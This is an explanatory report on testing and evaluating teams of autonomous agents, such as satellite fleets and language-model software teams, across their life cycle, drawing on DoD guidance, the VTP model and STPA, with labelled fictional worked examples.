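# Testing and Evaluating Teams of Autonomous Agents from Development to Operation

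## What a team of autonomous agents is and what testing it means

A team of autonomous agents is two or more machines or programs that share a mission. Each member senses, decides and acts without step-by-step human direction, and its actions affect the success of the others. Examples include satellite fleets, drone swarms and groups of language-model programs that divide a job between them. Testing and evaluating such a team means running it under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for its purpose. Engineers have mature methods for doing this with single machines whose behaviour stays fixed. These methods suit teams less well, because a team's behaviour depends on how its members interact and can change after the team enters service.

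NASA's *What is Starling* describes a mission in which four CubeSats (small satellites built to a standard modular size) in low-Earth orbit test ways for spacecraft to plan manoeuvres, network and coordinate without direct control from the ground. *Testing Multi-Agent Systems in the LLM Age* (Capsalis, 2025) uses a warehouse as its example. Warehouse robots have traditionally moved packages by following pre-programmed rules and exchanging fixed messages, but a warehouse might now use language-model agents that plan a delivery route, look up traffic data and negotiate with one another in ordinary English. Capsalis considers the newer kind more adaptable but also more prone to error, because a language model can invent an answer or use its tools inconsistently.

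### Agents, autonomy and artificial intelligence

An agent is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Agency comes in degrees. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) looks for four traits, adapted from older research on software agents: the system controls its own actions, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative towards an objective, and communicates with people and other systems. A thermostat responds to its surroundings but does not plan. A satellite that picks its next target and tells its neighbours its choice shows all four.

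The United States Department of Defense (DoD) distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), although people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence is one means by which the machine may carry it out. In the guidebook's example of a driverless ground vehicle, one component may use machine learning to interpret camera video, while the route planner runs on hand-written rules and another component combines their outputs to brake and steer. A vehicle with no machine learning could still be autonomous.

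The distinction affects what a tester measures. A tester can score an image classifier for accuracy before anyone knows which vehicle will carry it. Testing an autonomous system requires a mission setting, with the system's hardware and people in place, because the test measures what the whole system achieves.

For systems built on language models, Richard and colleagues divide what is being tested into levels. The model interprets and reasons. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the control loop that runs them. The deployed system consists of agents and human operators inside an organisation. Some behaviour appears only in the deployed system, so it may not work even if each agent performs well in tests. Good results for a model are likewise weak evidence about the agent built around it.

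### The shipping-watch fleet and the software-maintenance team

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a satellite network that monitors shipping. The network searches wide areas of ocean to learn normal traffic patterns and find vessels that may be doing something illegal. When it finds one, it must track the vessel while continuing the wide search. A central controller assigns tasks to the satellites, which differ in their capabilities, and operators work from a ground station.

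The running example adapts this network into a fleet of twelve satellites with one central controller and a ground crew. The example's numbers and mishaps are fictional. Each satellite is itself a small system of sensors, actuators, conventional control software and AI software, and its designers expect the AI software to change in orbit.

The other running example, also fictional, is a software-maintenance team of five language-model agents. A planner reads bug reports and splits them into tasks. Two coders write the changes, a reviewer checks them, and a deployer puts the accepted ones into live service. The work depends on the handovers between agents, and Capsalis recommends testing whether a handover still succeeds when someone rewords the request. He illustrates the reviewer's job with an expense claim of £100 for travel, £200 for meals and £50 for sundries. If a finance agent totals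 these at £400 instead of £350, a reviewer agent can flag the error. This check is less reliable if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent it checks, because both may then make the same mistake. This is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several agents fail together.

### Test, evaluation and the decision to use the system

Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, evaluation and the decision to put a system into service. Testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. The person who decides whether to use the system, usually someone outside the test organisation, weighs that evaluation against need, cost and schedule. Suppose the fleet finds 46 of the 50 vessels that testers placed in a trial. The 92 per cent detection rate is a test result, and the finding that it falls short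 of a 95 per cent criterion is an evaluation. A coastguard might still decide to use the fleet if its patrol boats find far fewer vessels.

People also confuse verification with validation. Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system meets the need it was ordered for, in the most realistic environment the testers can arrange. A system can pass one and fail the other. If the fleet's specification requires a report on each suspicious vessel within 30 minutes, and the reports arrive in 25, the fleet passes verification. But a vessel travelling at 20 knots covers about 15 kilometres in 25 minutes, so patrol crews who steer for the reported position find it gone. The fleet fails validation because its specification allows too much time for a report.

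Developmental testing runs alongside design. It starts while engineers are still writing requirements, to make sure they can measure and meet each one, and continues in order to find faults while they are cheap to repair. Operational testing checks whether the system does its job in conditions like those of real use. DoD (2024), a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists the qualities to evaluate as effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, for weapons, lethality. It also requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. For the cybersecurity part of operational testing, DoD (2023) asks for representative users and a representative environment, which may include maintainers, the help desk and the training material.

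One reason to keep operational testing separate is that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operation, as the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cautions (CNAS, 2025). For example, both coders in the maintenance team could score well on programming exercises while the human staff spend their mornings undoing the team's changes.

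The official guidance does not cover the second example, a team of language-model agents that maintains office software. The 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The 2025 guidebook excludes business systems that do not physically act. Testers of such a team can therefore apply the two documents only by analogy.

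### Why a team is harder to test than one machine

The number of possible conditions grows very fast with the number of team members. If a satellite can be healthy, partly blind, out of contact or under an intruder's control, one satellite has four possible states and twelve have 4¹², or 16,777,216, before counting weather or shipping. If the satellites were identical and their places in orbit made no difference, only the number in each state would matter, and the total would drop to 455. But Lanus and colleagues point out that identical satellites are interchangeable only in early testing, before learning or damage sets them apart. DoD's guidebook puts the possible combinations of conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system in the field in the billions to trillions. The fleet's testers had cut the link to each satellite in turn, and the controller handled the loss every time, but they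 had not tried cutting the links to two satellites at once, which would have meant testing 66 possible pairs. In the second month of service, two neighbouring satellites lost contact together, and a busy strait went unwatched for 40 minutes.

Each agent is also part of the others' environment. A tester can hold simulated weather constant, but the other agents react to whatever the agent under test does. In the Starling demonstration of 2023 and 2024, as NASA describes it, each satellite acted on its own best results and replanned whenever it received new information. Agents that replan this way can keep reacting to each other without settling on a plan. Satellites 7 and 8 of the fleet both saw a tanker switch off its transponder, and both turned to follow it. Each then received the other's plan, counted the tanker as covered and went back to searching. When they found it uncovered, both turned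 again, and after several rounds of this they lost it. Both satellites had passed their individual tests and followed their rules at every step. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning team behaviour that tests of the individual members did not show. Software teams have similar problems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists consistency conflicts and stragglers (members whose slowness holds up the rest) among the complexities that single agents do not have. Two coders who rewrite the same function at the same time produce a consistency conflict.

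Sometimes nobody can say whether a team behaved correctly. To pass or fail a trial, a tester relies on a test oracle, the rule or procedure for deciding whether an observed behaviour was correct. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains that a bad oracle can reject valid behaviour or let a defect through. The oracle for a single camera is simple, because the testers know where the ship is and can compare that with the camera's output. Lanus and colleagues think correct behaviour may not be definable for the whole constellation, particularly after conditions have changed and the AI components have learned. Even a single language-model agent can be hard to judge. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes such agents' correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request can produce several different acceptable answers, so a check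 against a single expected output will reject good work. The fleet had no clear oracle when three vessels went dark within an hour and only two satellites were in a position to follow. The controller chose two tankers and let a trawler go, and the trawler turned out to be carrying weapons. The ground crew could not agree on whether the controller had made an error. The tankers were a reasonable choice given the information it had at the time, and no requirement specified how to rank different kinds of vessel.

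Finally, the members of a team may change after testing. Lanus and colleagues describe two ways a satellite's software can change after launch. The ground station can send new code, or the AI components can learn from their surroundings and from joint decisions with other satellites. The first has already happened on a real swarm, as NASA (2025) reports that the Starling satellites tried out an updated version of their autonomy software in orbit that summer. Learning is harder to notice. DoD's guidebook describes results for a system that learns in service as a "snapshot", and gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and from then on avoids anything brown. Richard and colleagues add that stored memory has a similar effect, so an agent can differ from one week to the next although nobody has declared a change. After months of false alarms over one fishing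 ground, the fleet's satellites had learned to give small boats there a low priority. When smugglers began using small boats there, the ground crew received no report, even though the software still had the version number that the testers had approved.

### Development, manufacturing, deployment and operation

These four words come from hardware, and they need some translation before they fit programs.

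| Stage | Satellite fleet | Software-maintenance team |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Design and prototyping of spacecraft, sensors, controller and control software | Choice of model; writing of instructions, tools and handover rules |
| Manufacturing | Assembly of each satellite from physical parts | Building a release and copying it |
| Deployment | Launch and entry into service | Installation with access to real code and live systems |
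| Operation | Search and tracking, with new code from the ground | Work on real bug reports, while memory builds up |

Physical and software agents differ most in how they are made. According to *Starling Swarm Flight Results*, a Starling satellite contains star trackers, reaction wheels, deployable solar panels, a GPS receiver, radios and controllers for propulsion and heat. Parts and workmanship vary, so two satellites built from the same drawings can behave differently. Copies of a program are identical, so a defect in one is present in all of them.

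A software release can still differ from what its developers tested. Engineers sometimes compress or convert a model to run on different equipment, and under DoD's 2024 manual, testers should consider how this may affect its performance. A release of the maintenance team includes the code, the model version, the written instructions, the tool permissions and any stored memory, all of which shape what the agents do. The record of all these is the baseline, the configuration to which the test evidence applies. If a supplier replaces the model behind one of the coders, the evidence no longer applies to the current team, even if the owner's staff changed nothing.

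Lanus and colleagues treat the satellite fleet's launch as the deployment cutoff because engineers cannot easily recall a satellite, but their life-cycle model continues testing into operation. The maintenance team has no such cutoff. Its developers may use what DoD's guidebook calls continuous integration and delivery, in which programmers submit small changes often and automated tests run on each one before it goes out to users. The team could pass through manufacturing and deployment several times in a week. The satellites pass through these stages once as hardware and again as software with every code push. For this reason, according to the guidebook, testers of such machines are expected to keep two schedules, one at the pace of the hardware and a faster one for the code.

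## Planning tests across the whole life cycle

A team's behaviour can change after release, so its test plan has to run from the first written requirement to the last software update. Systems engineers already have a mature plan, called the "Vee", for the years before delivery. Lanus and colleagues keep the Vee for work up to launch and add two phases after that. DoD has since moved its guidance in the same direction.

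### The Vee and its assumptions

The Vee takes its name from the shape of its diagram. Going down the left side, engineers divide the system into smaller and smaller parts and write requirements for each level. Going up the right side, they test the smallest parts, then join them and test the result, until they reach the complete system. Engineers write the tests for each level together with its requirements, so they design the test of the whole system first and run it almost last.

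The fleet's top requirement is to report each suspicious vessel within 30 minutes. On the way down, engineers plan a sea trial to check this, then write requirements and tests for a satellite, and then for each camera, radio and program. On the way up, they test the radio first, then the satellite, then the fleet. Planning the trial so early helps them find a requirement that nobody can test while it is still easy to rewrite.

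Lanus and colleagues point out that the Vee rests on assumptions that do not hold for a team of agents. One is that engineers can list every requirement at the start. The fleet's surroundings keep changing, and nobody can define in advance how it should respond to every change or predict what an adversary will be able to do in five years. For example, when three vessels went dark within an hour, the ground crew had no requirement that set whether tankers or trawlers took priority.

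The Vee also assumes that engineers can divide each requirement among the parts. But different groups of satellites can do the same job, with different strengths and from different positions. Suppose satellite 3 takes 18 minutes to identify a vessel and another 8 to reach a ground station, while satellite 9 takes 6 minutes to identify a vessel and another 20 to reach its ground station. Both report in 26 minutes, within the required 30. If engineers had split the 30 minutes evenly between identification and delivery, each satellite would have failed one of the two tests. Satellites that meet the deadline on their own can also miss it when they work together. If the controller has satellite 3 identify the vessel and satellite 9 deliver the report, the report takes 38 minutes.

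Finally, in the Vee model, maintenance means repairing a product that otherwise behaves as it did at delivery. But the fleet's satellites receive new code and learn, so their behavior changes after delivery. For example, they learned to treat small boats as unimportant.

Software developers often deal with uncertain requirements by building a little, testing it and revising the plan in short cycles. Lanus and colleagues allow for several rounds of the Vee on the ground but see limited use for short cycles after launch.

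### The VTP model

Lanus and colleagues call their extended plan the VTP model. The V is the Vee, which covers everything up to launch, and the T phase is testing during operation. The P phase is a feedback loop that carries what testers learn into the deployed system and the next design.

Testers run tests in the T phase for several reasons. If the coastguard changes the mission and the ground station sends new code to some of the satellites, testers repeat all the relevant earlier tests and add new ones for the change. If the AI software has been learning, they test whether it has learned the right actions. Debris and wear damage the hardware, so testers check it for faults at regular intervals. Attackers develop new methods, so engineers update the software that detects intrusions, and testers test the AI for newly discovered weaknesses. They also check for data drift, in which the data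 the system receives comes to differ from the data it was built on.

The model has no rules for how much learning, wear or drift should trigger a test, or for who decides. The fleet's owner would have to write them. Without those rules, the satellites' reduced attention to small boats would count as learning, but nobody would be required to test it.

To illustrate the P phase, Lanus and colleagues describe automated tests that check whether an adversary has compromised each agent in service. Engineers use the results in the next algorithm update, and a new round of independent tests checks that the update works. In the fleet, a test in orbit might show that eight satellites now ignore boats shorter than 15 metres. Engineers would send those eight a correction and add a limit on that kind of learning to the requirements for the next fleet. The correction changes the baseline, so testers would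 have to repeat the relevant tests before relying on it. The maintenance team's developers can change the design itself within a day, so correcting the current system and designing the next one are almost the same job for them.

### Three questions for every test plan

Planners using the VTP model work out their own tests at each stage of the system's life, because the model does not provide a list. They ask which engineering disciplines have methods for testing the system, which parts each test joins together, and how much each test can reveal for its cost. Lanus and colleagues call these three considerations the field of study, the hierarchy of test and test plan efficiency.

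A satellite combines AI, ordinary software, electronics and moving parts, and each has its own test methods. For a neural network, testers add noise to the inputs and measure how far performance falls. For code they can read, they measure how many statements and branches the tests run. For bought-in programs they cannot see inside, they choose inputs and check the outputs. For physical parts, they use statistics to work out how much each condition contributes to variation in performance. Some behaviour involves all of these at once. For example, a satellite may need to learn to move to a better position when cloud blocks its view, and testing this requires the sensor, AI, control software and actuators to work together. Where people share the job, testers also draw on psychology, because an operator's attention and understanding of the machines affect the mission.

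In the hierarchy of test, the complete system at one level becomes a component at the next. For example, engineers combine cameras, actuators and software into a satellite and test it. Once the satellites form a fleet, testers also check whether messages reach the ground station and whether the satellites' combined view covers enough sea. Parts that passed their own tests can still fail when combined. Lanus and colleagues imagine bought-in control software that is not designed for the range of values a particular sensor produces and may crash when it receives them. Testers also have less control over conditions at fleet level. They cannot create a storm, but they can record its effect when one occurs, and they can simulate an attack.

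Tests become more realistic and more expensive towards the top of the hierarchy, so efficiency matters. A script can exercise one function thousands of times overnight, often with a known right answer for each run, whereas a fleet trial ties up satellites, crews and ships. Lanus and colleagues therefore favour exhaustive tests for small components and covering arrays for the stage when engineers join the parts. Covering arrays are economical sets of tests that include every combination of a few conditions. At the top, Lanus and colleagues favour having planners choose tests one at a time, based on earlier results. The savings depend on the lower levels working as expected. If a component test has missed a fault, testers may have to trace it down through every level.

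The shipping-watch network provides three worked cases.

| System under test | Phase | Field of study | Hierarchy of test | Test plan efficiency | Goal | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | Unit testing | AI; knowledge of the mission environment | Functions in the code, with simulated inputs | Scripted runs that stress all types of input | Reliability, robustness, performance and bias | Combinations of conditions, plus adaptive choice of further tests |
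| Satellite | Systems integration testing | The above, plus other software, electronics and mechanics | Algorithm, sensors, actuators and control software | Full satellite in a simulated space environment; focus on interactions | Performance, reliability, cybersecurity and interoperability | Designed experiment on software connections and environmental conditions |
| Constellation with ground operators | Operation | The above, plus psychology | Satellites, ground station, operators and environment | Real environment; focus on mission objectives and changes in performance | Mission accomplishment | Designed experiment in which crews face several scenarios |

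To illustrate testing the algorithm, Lanus and colleagues use the central controller. They propose planting suspicious vessels in historical shipping data and varying their country of origin, type, size and location. Simulation needs few enough resources that testers can try many combinations. For the satellite, testers would feed simulated inputs to real hardware. They would select scenarios in which the algorithm had done well, moderately or badly, and vary the weather and whether an adversary is active. The number of qualified mission controllers limits how many constellation tests can be run. Testers would give each crew several scenarios and compare its results across them, which helps separate the crew's skill from the fleet's performance.

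### Whether low-level results predict mission success

Lanus and colleagues invented the three cases to show how a planner would use the model, and they call for trials on other systems. The whole approach depends on whether the results of low-level tests can predict mission success, which they leave as an open question.

Mission trials alone are usually too few to establish how reliable a fleet is. Suppose the owner can afford twelve full exercises in orbit, and the fleet succeeds in all of them. If the exercises are alike and independent, a fleet with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would do this about one time in twenty, because 0.78¹² is roughly 0.05.

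Tests of single satellites are more plentiful, but they can give the same results for fleets with very different chances of success. Suppose each satellite fails 1 per cent of the time, and the mission succeeds if at least ten of the twelve work. If the failures are independent, three or more satellites fail together about once in 5,000 missions. If every failure comes from a shared software fault that stops all twelve, the mission fails once in 100. Tests of one satellite at a time would show a 1 per cent failure rate in both fleets. Neither mission failure rate includes failures caused by interactions between satellites, such as when the two satellites kept turning towards the same tanker and away again.

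A reliable early warning would still be valuable, because some tests of the whole constellation are possible only after launch, when engineers can no longer change most of the system.

Lanus and two of her co-authors, Freeman and Panchal, later worked on the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The project included a mock military programme in which a Lego robot stood in for a ground vehicle that would carry troops and cargo across a minefield. The researchers linked models of the mission and vehicle to the test plan, the results and the displays that managers use to make decisions. In a mock design review, they showed how a problem found in a test could change the vehicle's design, its operation and later tests. This feedback resembles that in the P phase, but the project used a single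 robot, and a demonstration cannot establish that such planning leads to better systems.

The same project reviewed published research on testing software that contains machine learning and found notably less work on integration and deployment than on the learning model by itself. Planners therefore have less research to draw on when they begin to join components into a working system.

### The Defense Department's approach

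Military testers were asking for help with planning long before the VTP model. In August 2009, testers and developers from the US armed services met at Fort Hood, Texas, to discuss unmanned systems. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues, 2010) lists their difficulties, including a lack of recorded methods and lessons, more data than anyone could evaluate, and undesirable emergent behaviour. The testers also wanted to join projects earlier and stay involved after a test to find out why things had happened. Ferreira and colleagues proposed a decision-support tool called PATFrame (Prescriptive and Adaptive Testing Framework), in an effort led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They hoped it would predict when a test system needed to adapt. In 2010 it was still a proposal, with no results from use.

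In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, DoD describes its traditional practice as a "waterfall", a sequence of separate test programmes that mainly supported decisions at major milestones. It wants testing to become a continuum, with testers supplying information from the earliest prototypes to improvements in service. How often they test depends on how often the system changes, which may be weekly or daily. DoD acknowledges a conflict between speed and quality, because testers must report in time to be useful without making their conclusions less credible. A tester with one day to judge each release of the maintenance team would face this problem constantly.

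Within the continuum, DoD recommends a repeated cycle that starts with large batches of cheap experiments on important AI components to find where performance begins to break down. Testers drop cases where they already know the AI will fail or easily succeed, because these add little evidence, and run expensive, realistic tests on the rest. If the realistic tests produce different results from the cheap experiments, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulation or its assumptions. Testers correct the flaw and repeat the affected experiments. They then add components or widen the operating conditions and repeat the cycle until they have tested the complete system.

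Both approaches use many cheap tests to choose a few costly ones. The guidebook's method treats the cheap tests' results more cautiously, using each realistic test to check the simulation as well, whereas planners who follow the VTP model assume that the lower levels work. DoD also warns that integration tests are necessary but may not reveal all emergent behaviour. Its companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), calls for these tests to inform both the developers and the people who plan how to use the system, to avoid costly rework.

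Testing across the life cycle produces evidence ranging from thousands of simulated runs to a handful of live trials. The test team combines this evidence into a single assurance argument, a structured case that the system is fit for a stated use. The responsible official uses this argument to decide whether to certify the system.

Unlike the guidebook, which only gives advice, Manual 5000.101, issued by DoD in December 2024, sets requirements. Operational testing must keep pace with the development of the AI model and continue while the system is in service. The programme manager must set out in advance the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for detecting changes in the design or environment, and must list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as the system and the threats to it change. These requirements fill part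 of the gap in the VTP model by making someone responsible for deciding when to retest. Directive 3000.09 adds separate retesting requirements for weapon systems.

However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It would cover a classifier that the fleet uses to recognise ships, if the classifier was trained on labelled pictures, but not the central controller that coordinates the team, if the controller learned to assign satellites through reinforcement learning.

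The exclusion was still in place in mid-2026. DoD, which now uses the name Department of War (DoW), lists the manual under its original date and without amendments in *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and shows no revision of the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98. The log cannot be used to check whether the autonomous-systems guidebook is current, because it omits even the September 2025 edition. DoD plans to expand that guidebook with case studies, including some on swarms, so planners should look for a newer edition before relying on the 2025 one.

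Rules for buying systems also affect whether testing continues. According to DoD's guidebook, traditional acquisition assumes that a system stays the same after deployment and needs no further testing. A programme planned on this assumption may reach the T phase with no money or staff for it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines more broadly whether existing acquisition routes can keep pace with AI systems whose data and models keep changing.

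### A plan for the satellite fleet

The coastguard, which owns the fleet, could have written the plan below before design began. The plan follows the VTP model and borrows two practices from DoD: testers compare each realistic test with the simulation, and the owner decides before launch what will trigger a retest. Independent testers advise on the requirements from the start and take charge of the tests once the satellites have to work as a team. Before approving the launch, the owner also sets aside money for tests in orbit. All the numbers are fictional.

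| Phase | Question | Tester | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V: requirements | Can testers measure every mission need, and which situations have no agreed right answer? | Developers, with advice from independent testers and patrol crews | A draft test for each requirement; a list of unresolved situations | Owner approves the requirements or has them rewritten |
| V: controller in simulation | Does the controller assign satellites well in varied traffic and weather? | Developers | 50,000 simulated days with planted vessels | Chief engineer moves to hardware tests or orders changes |
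| V: one satellite | Does the software work with real sensors and actuators? | Developers, with independent observers | 240 runs on real hardware; comparison with the simulation | Programme manager approves production or orders repairs |
| V: whole team on the ground | Do twelve satellites and the controller work together, even with broken links? | Independent testers | Twelve linked flight computers; trials of all 66 pairs of lost links | Programme manager accepts the team or returns it to the developers |
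| V: before launch | Does the evidence support the intended use, and in what conditions? | Independent evaluators | One argument covering all results, the baseline and known gaps; agreed triggers | Owner launches, delays or narrows the permitted use |
| T: first three months in orbit | Does the fleet help real crews to reach suspicious vessels? | Independent testers with ground and patrol crews | Twelve exercises with hired vessels | Owner permits full service, limited service or further trials |
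| T: routine operation | Have the satellites, their learning, the shipping or the threats changed? | Operators, with quarterly checks by independent testers | Monthly repeats of standard cases; hardware and software records | Operations chief continues service, or restricts it and reports a trigger |
| T: after a trigger | Is the changed fleet still fit for its mission? | Independent testers | Repeats of affected tests; new tests of the change | Owner restores, limits or ends the service |
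| P: feedback | What needs to change in this fleet and in the next design? | Developers and independent testers | Faults and surprises from orbit, with the requirements they concern | Owner approves corrections for testing and revises the next fleet's requirements |

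## Turning a mission into requirements and measures

A tester cannot pass or fail a fleet on a mission such as "watch shipping" until someone turns it into statements that a trial could prove false. DoD's 2025 guidebook warns that developers' requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

The basic steps of planning a test are the same for autonomous systems as for others, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a roadmap from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses. Testers identify the tasks the system will do in use, choose measurable outcomes for those tasks, and list the conditions likely to affect the outcomes. They then pick test points that let them infer performance across the conditions. The usual techniques for each step are less effective when the system is autonomous.

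The fleet's task is to help patrol crews reach suspicious vessels. Its original requirement, a report within 30 minutes, did not ensure this. A better measure is the distance between the vessel and the position the crew receives. The fleet can keep this distance short by sending the vessel's course and speed, so the crew can steer for where the vessel will be.

The conditions define the operating envelope, the range in which the team is meant to work and for which there is evidence that it does. The fleet's envelope has to include small boats, because smugglers use them. The owner sets a separate threshold for each size of vessel because, if one vessel in twenty is a small boat, a fleet that misses every small boat can still find 95 per cent of all vessels.

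A threshold also needs a stated confidence level, because a trial covers only a sample of what the fleet will meet. If a requirement asks for 95 per cent confidence, the pass rule must give a fleet below the threshold at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing. In the earlier trial, the fleet found 46 of 50 planted vessels, or 92 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, that result shows only that the true detection rate is at least about 83 per cent. To demonstrate a true rate of at least 95 per cent at the same confidence, the fleet would have to find 59 vessels out of 59.

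The table gives three requirements for each team. All the numbers are fictional.

| Team | Requirement | Conditions | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | The patrol crew receives a predicted position within 3 km of the vessel, no more than 30 minutes after it switches off its transponder | Patrolled waters; vessels over 8 m; waves up to 4 m; at least ten satellites in contact | At least 90 per cent of planted vessels of each size, with 95 per cent confidence |
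| Fleet | A satellite observes every listed strait at least once every 20 minutes | Any two satellites out of contact | At least 95 per cent of simulated days for each of the 66 pairs, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Fleet | No satellite releases a suspicious vessel until another satellite or the ground crew has confirmed taking it over | All conditions, inside and outside the envelope | No breach in any trial, and an analysis of how one could happen |
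| Software | The team fixes a bug within one working day, and nobody reopens the report or undoes the change within 30 days | Services that have automated tests; changes under 300 lines | At least 80 per cent of bugs, with 90 per cent confidence |
| Software | The team passes the work to a person within 15 minutes if a request falls outside those limits, or if agents still disagree after three exchanges | Planted requests, some of them reworded | At least 95 per cent of requests, with 95 per cent confidence |
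| Software | The deployer never puts a change into service unless the reviewer has accepted that exact version | All conditions | No breach in any trial, and proof that the live system blocks unapproved changes |

No number of trials without a breach can prove that a breach will never happen. If testers run 300 independent trials without a breach, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that a breach happens in fewer than about 1 per cent of such trials. The software team's owner can address this with a digital signature check. The reviewer signs each accepted version, and the live system refuses any version without a valid signature. Testers then have a small, fixed piece of code to check. The satellites have no equivalent safeguard, because a safe release depends on the information two machines hold about each other.

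### Finding the behaviour to forbid

According to DoD's guidebook, when no operator is in control of a machine, responsibility for its safety shifts from the user to the people who design, develop and test it. They have to work out in advance what the machine must not do. Engineers traditionally use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they consider what would happen if each part failed, or fault tree analysis, in which they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. Stensrud and colleagues argue in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* that both methods fall short on emergent behaviour and failures of coordination. For example, the fleet lost a tanker between satellites 7 and 8 although every part of both satellites was working.

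System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind. Thomas (2024), in *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, explains that it treats accidents as a problem of control as well as of failure. Engineers prevent them by constraining how components behave and interact. In STPA, a controller is any person or program that directs something else. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. If that model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even when it is working correctly.

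The analysis has four steps, applied here to the lost tanker:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that a smuggler reaches port without an inspection. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. Here, the hazard is that no satellite is following a suspicious vessel although the fleet's records show it as covered.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Analysts draw who controls what, with commands running down the diagram and feedback running up. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, shows a human operator at the top, automated controllers below, and equipment such as turbines and pumps at the bottom. In the fleet, the ground crew directs the central controller, which assigns the satellites, and each satellite points its own camera. Satellites 7 and 8 also send each other their plans, so the diagram needs a sideways link.
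3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask whether it would be dangerous for the controller to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. One of the answers for the fleet is: "Satellite 7 releases the tanker while satellite 8 is not following it."
4. **Find the scenarios that could cause them.** Each satellite released the tanker because it had received the other's plan and assumed that the other held the track.

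This analysis produces the fleet's third requirement. A plan to follow a vessel no longer counts as following it, and a satellite keeps the track until it receives a confirmation. If the confirmation gets lost, both satellites follow the tanker, which ties up an extra camera but keeps the ship in view. Too many duplicate tracks would leave the fleet short of cameras for its wide search, so testers also need to measure the time satellites spend on duplicates. Testers can also recreate the scenario by delaying the messages between two neighbouring satellites and checking whether either one releases a vessel too early.

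DoD's guidebook includes STPA among its methods for planning tests. *Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024), a set of slides from the US Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), proposes using it to trace how information moves between people and machines. The slides base the case for this modelling on the premise that most accidents and mission failures will come from a person or machine misinterpreting information, which leads to errors in transferring control or authority. The modelling did not establish this premise, but the lost tanker fits it.

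#### Extending the analysis to teams

Satellite 7's release of the tanker is dangerous only because of what satellite 8 does at the same time. Standard STPA can express this, as the example shows, but only if the analyst thinks of satellite 8 while examining satellite 7's command. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes the interactions that a more systematic method would have to cover: team members establish roles, change who has authority over a function, maintain a shared understanding, coordinate, and help one another complete control loops.

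Kopeikin's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, turns this framework into an extension called STPA-Teaming. The analyst looks for unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, including gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Two satellites that can each hold or release a track have four possible combinations, with a gap if both release it and an overlap if both hold it. Twelve satellites have 4,096 combinations for a single vessel. Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction to keep such numbers manageable. For the fleet, an analyst could reduce the combinations to three cases, in which no satellite, one satellite, or more than one satellite holds the track.

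Kopeikin applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of danger that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one case study by the method's developer. It does not show how many causes the method misses or whether other analysts would find the same ones.

Stensrud and colleagues used a related extension, STPA-Coordination, on multi-drone missions in a certification programme at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observers had recorded poor communication, unclear roles, and mismatches between what the human operators intended and what the autonomous agents were doing. The last two problems can occur even with perfect radio links, so the number of messages delivered is a poor measure of coordination.

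### From team results to measures of each agent

Requirements let testers judge whether a team passes or fails. To find out why a team is doing well or badly, testers also need agent-level measures, which describe what one member does, but few of these exist. Cheney and King, two US Air Force officers, built a test bed for cooperating uncrewed systems around a wide-area search. They name the lack of measures specific to autonomy as an obstacle to testing such systems, along with complex designs and an unlimited number of test conditions.

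SERC's *Performance Measures for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Satellite Systems* (2020) proposes a way to derive performance measures. In this project, researchers at Purdue University and Virginia Tech studied networks of satellites designed to detect and track fire plumes in the United States. They began with a very general description of the network and added detail step by step, deriving more measures at each stage.

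At the most general stage, testers treat each satellite as a black box. They know its inputs, actuators, objectives, and communication channels to other satellites and the ground, but not how it makes decisions. This is enough to define measures before anyone has chosen the software. For the shipping fleet, testers could measure the share of planted vessels the fleet reports, the longest time a strait goes unwatched, and how often two satellites point at the same ship.

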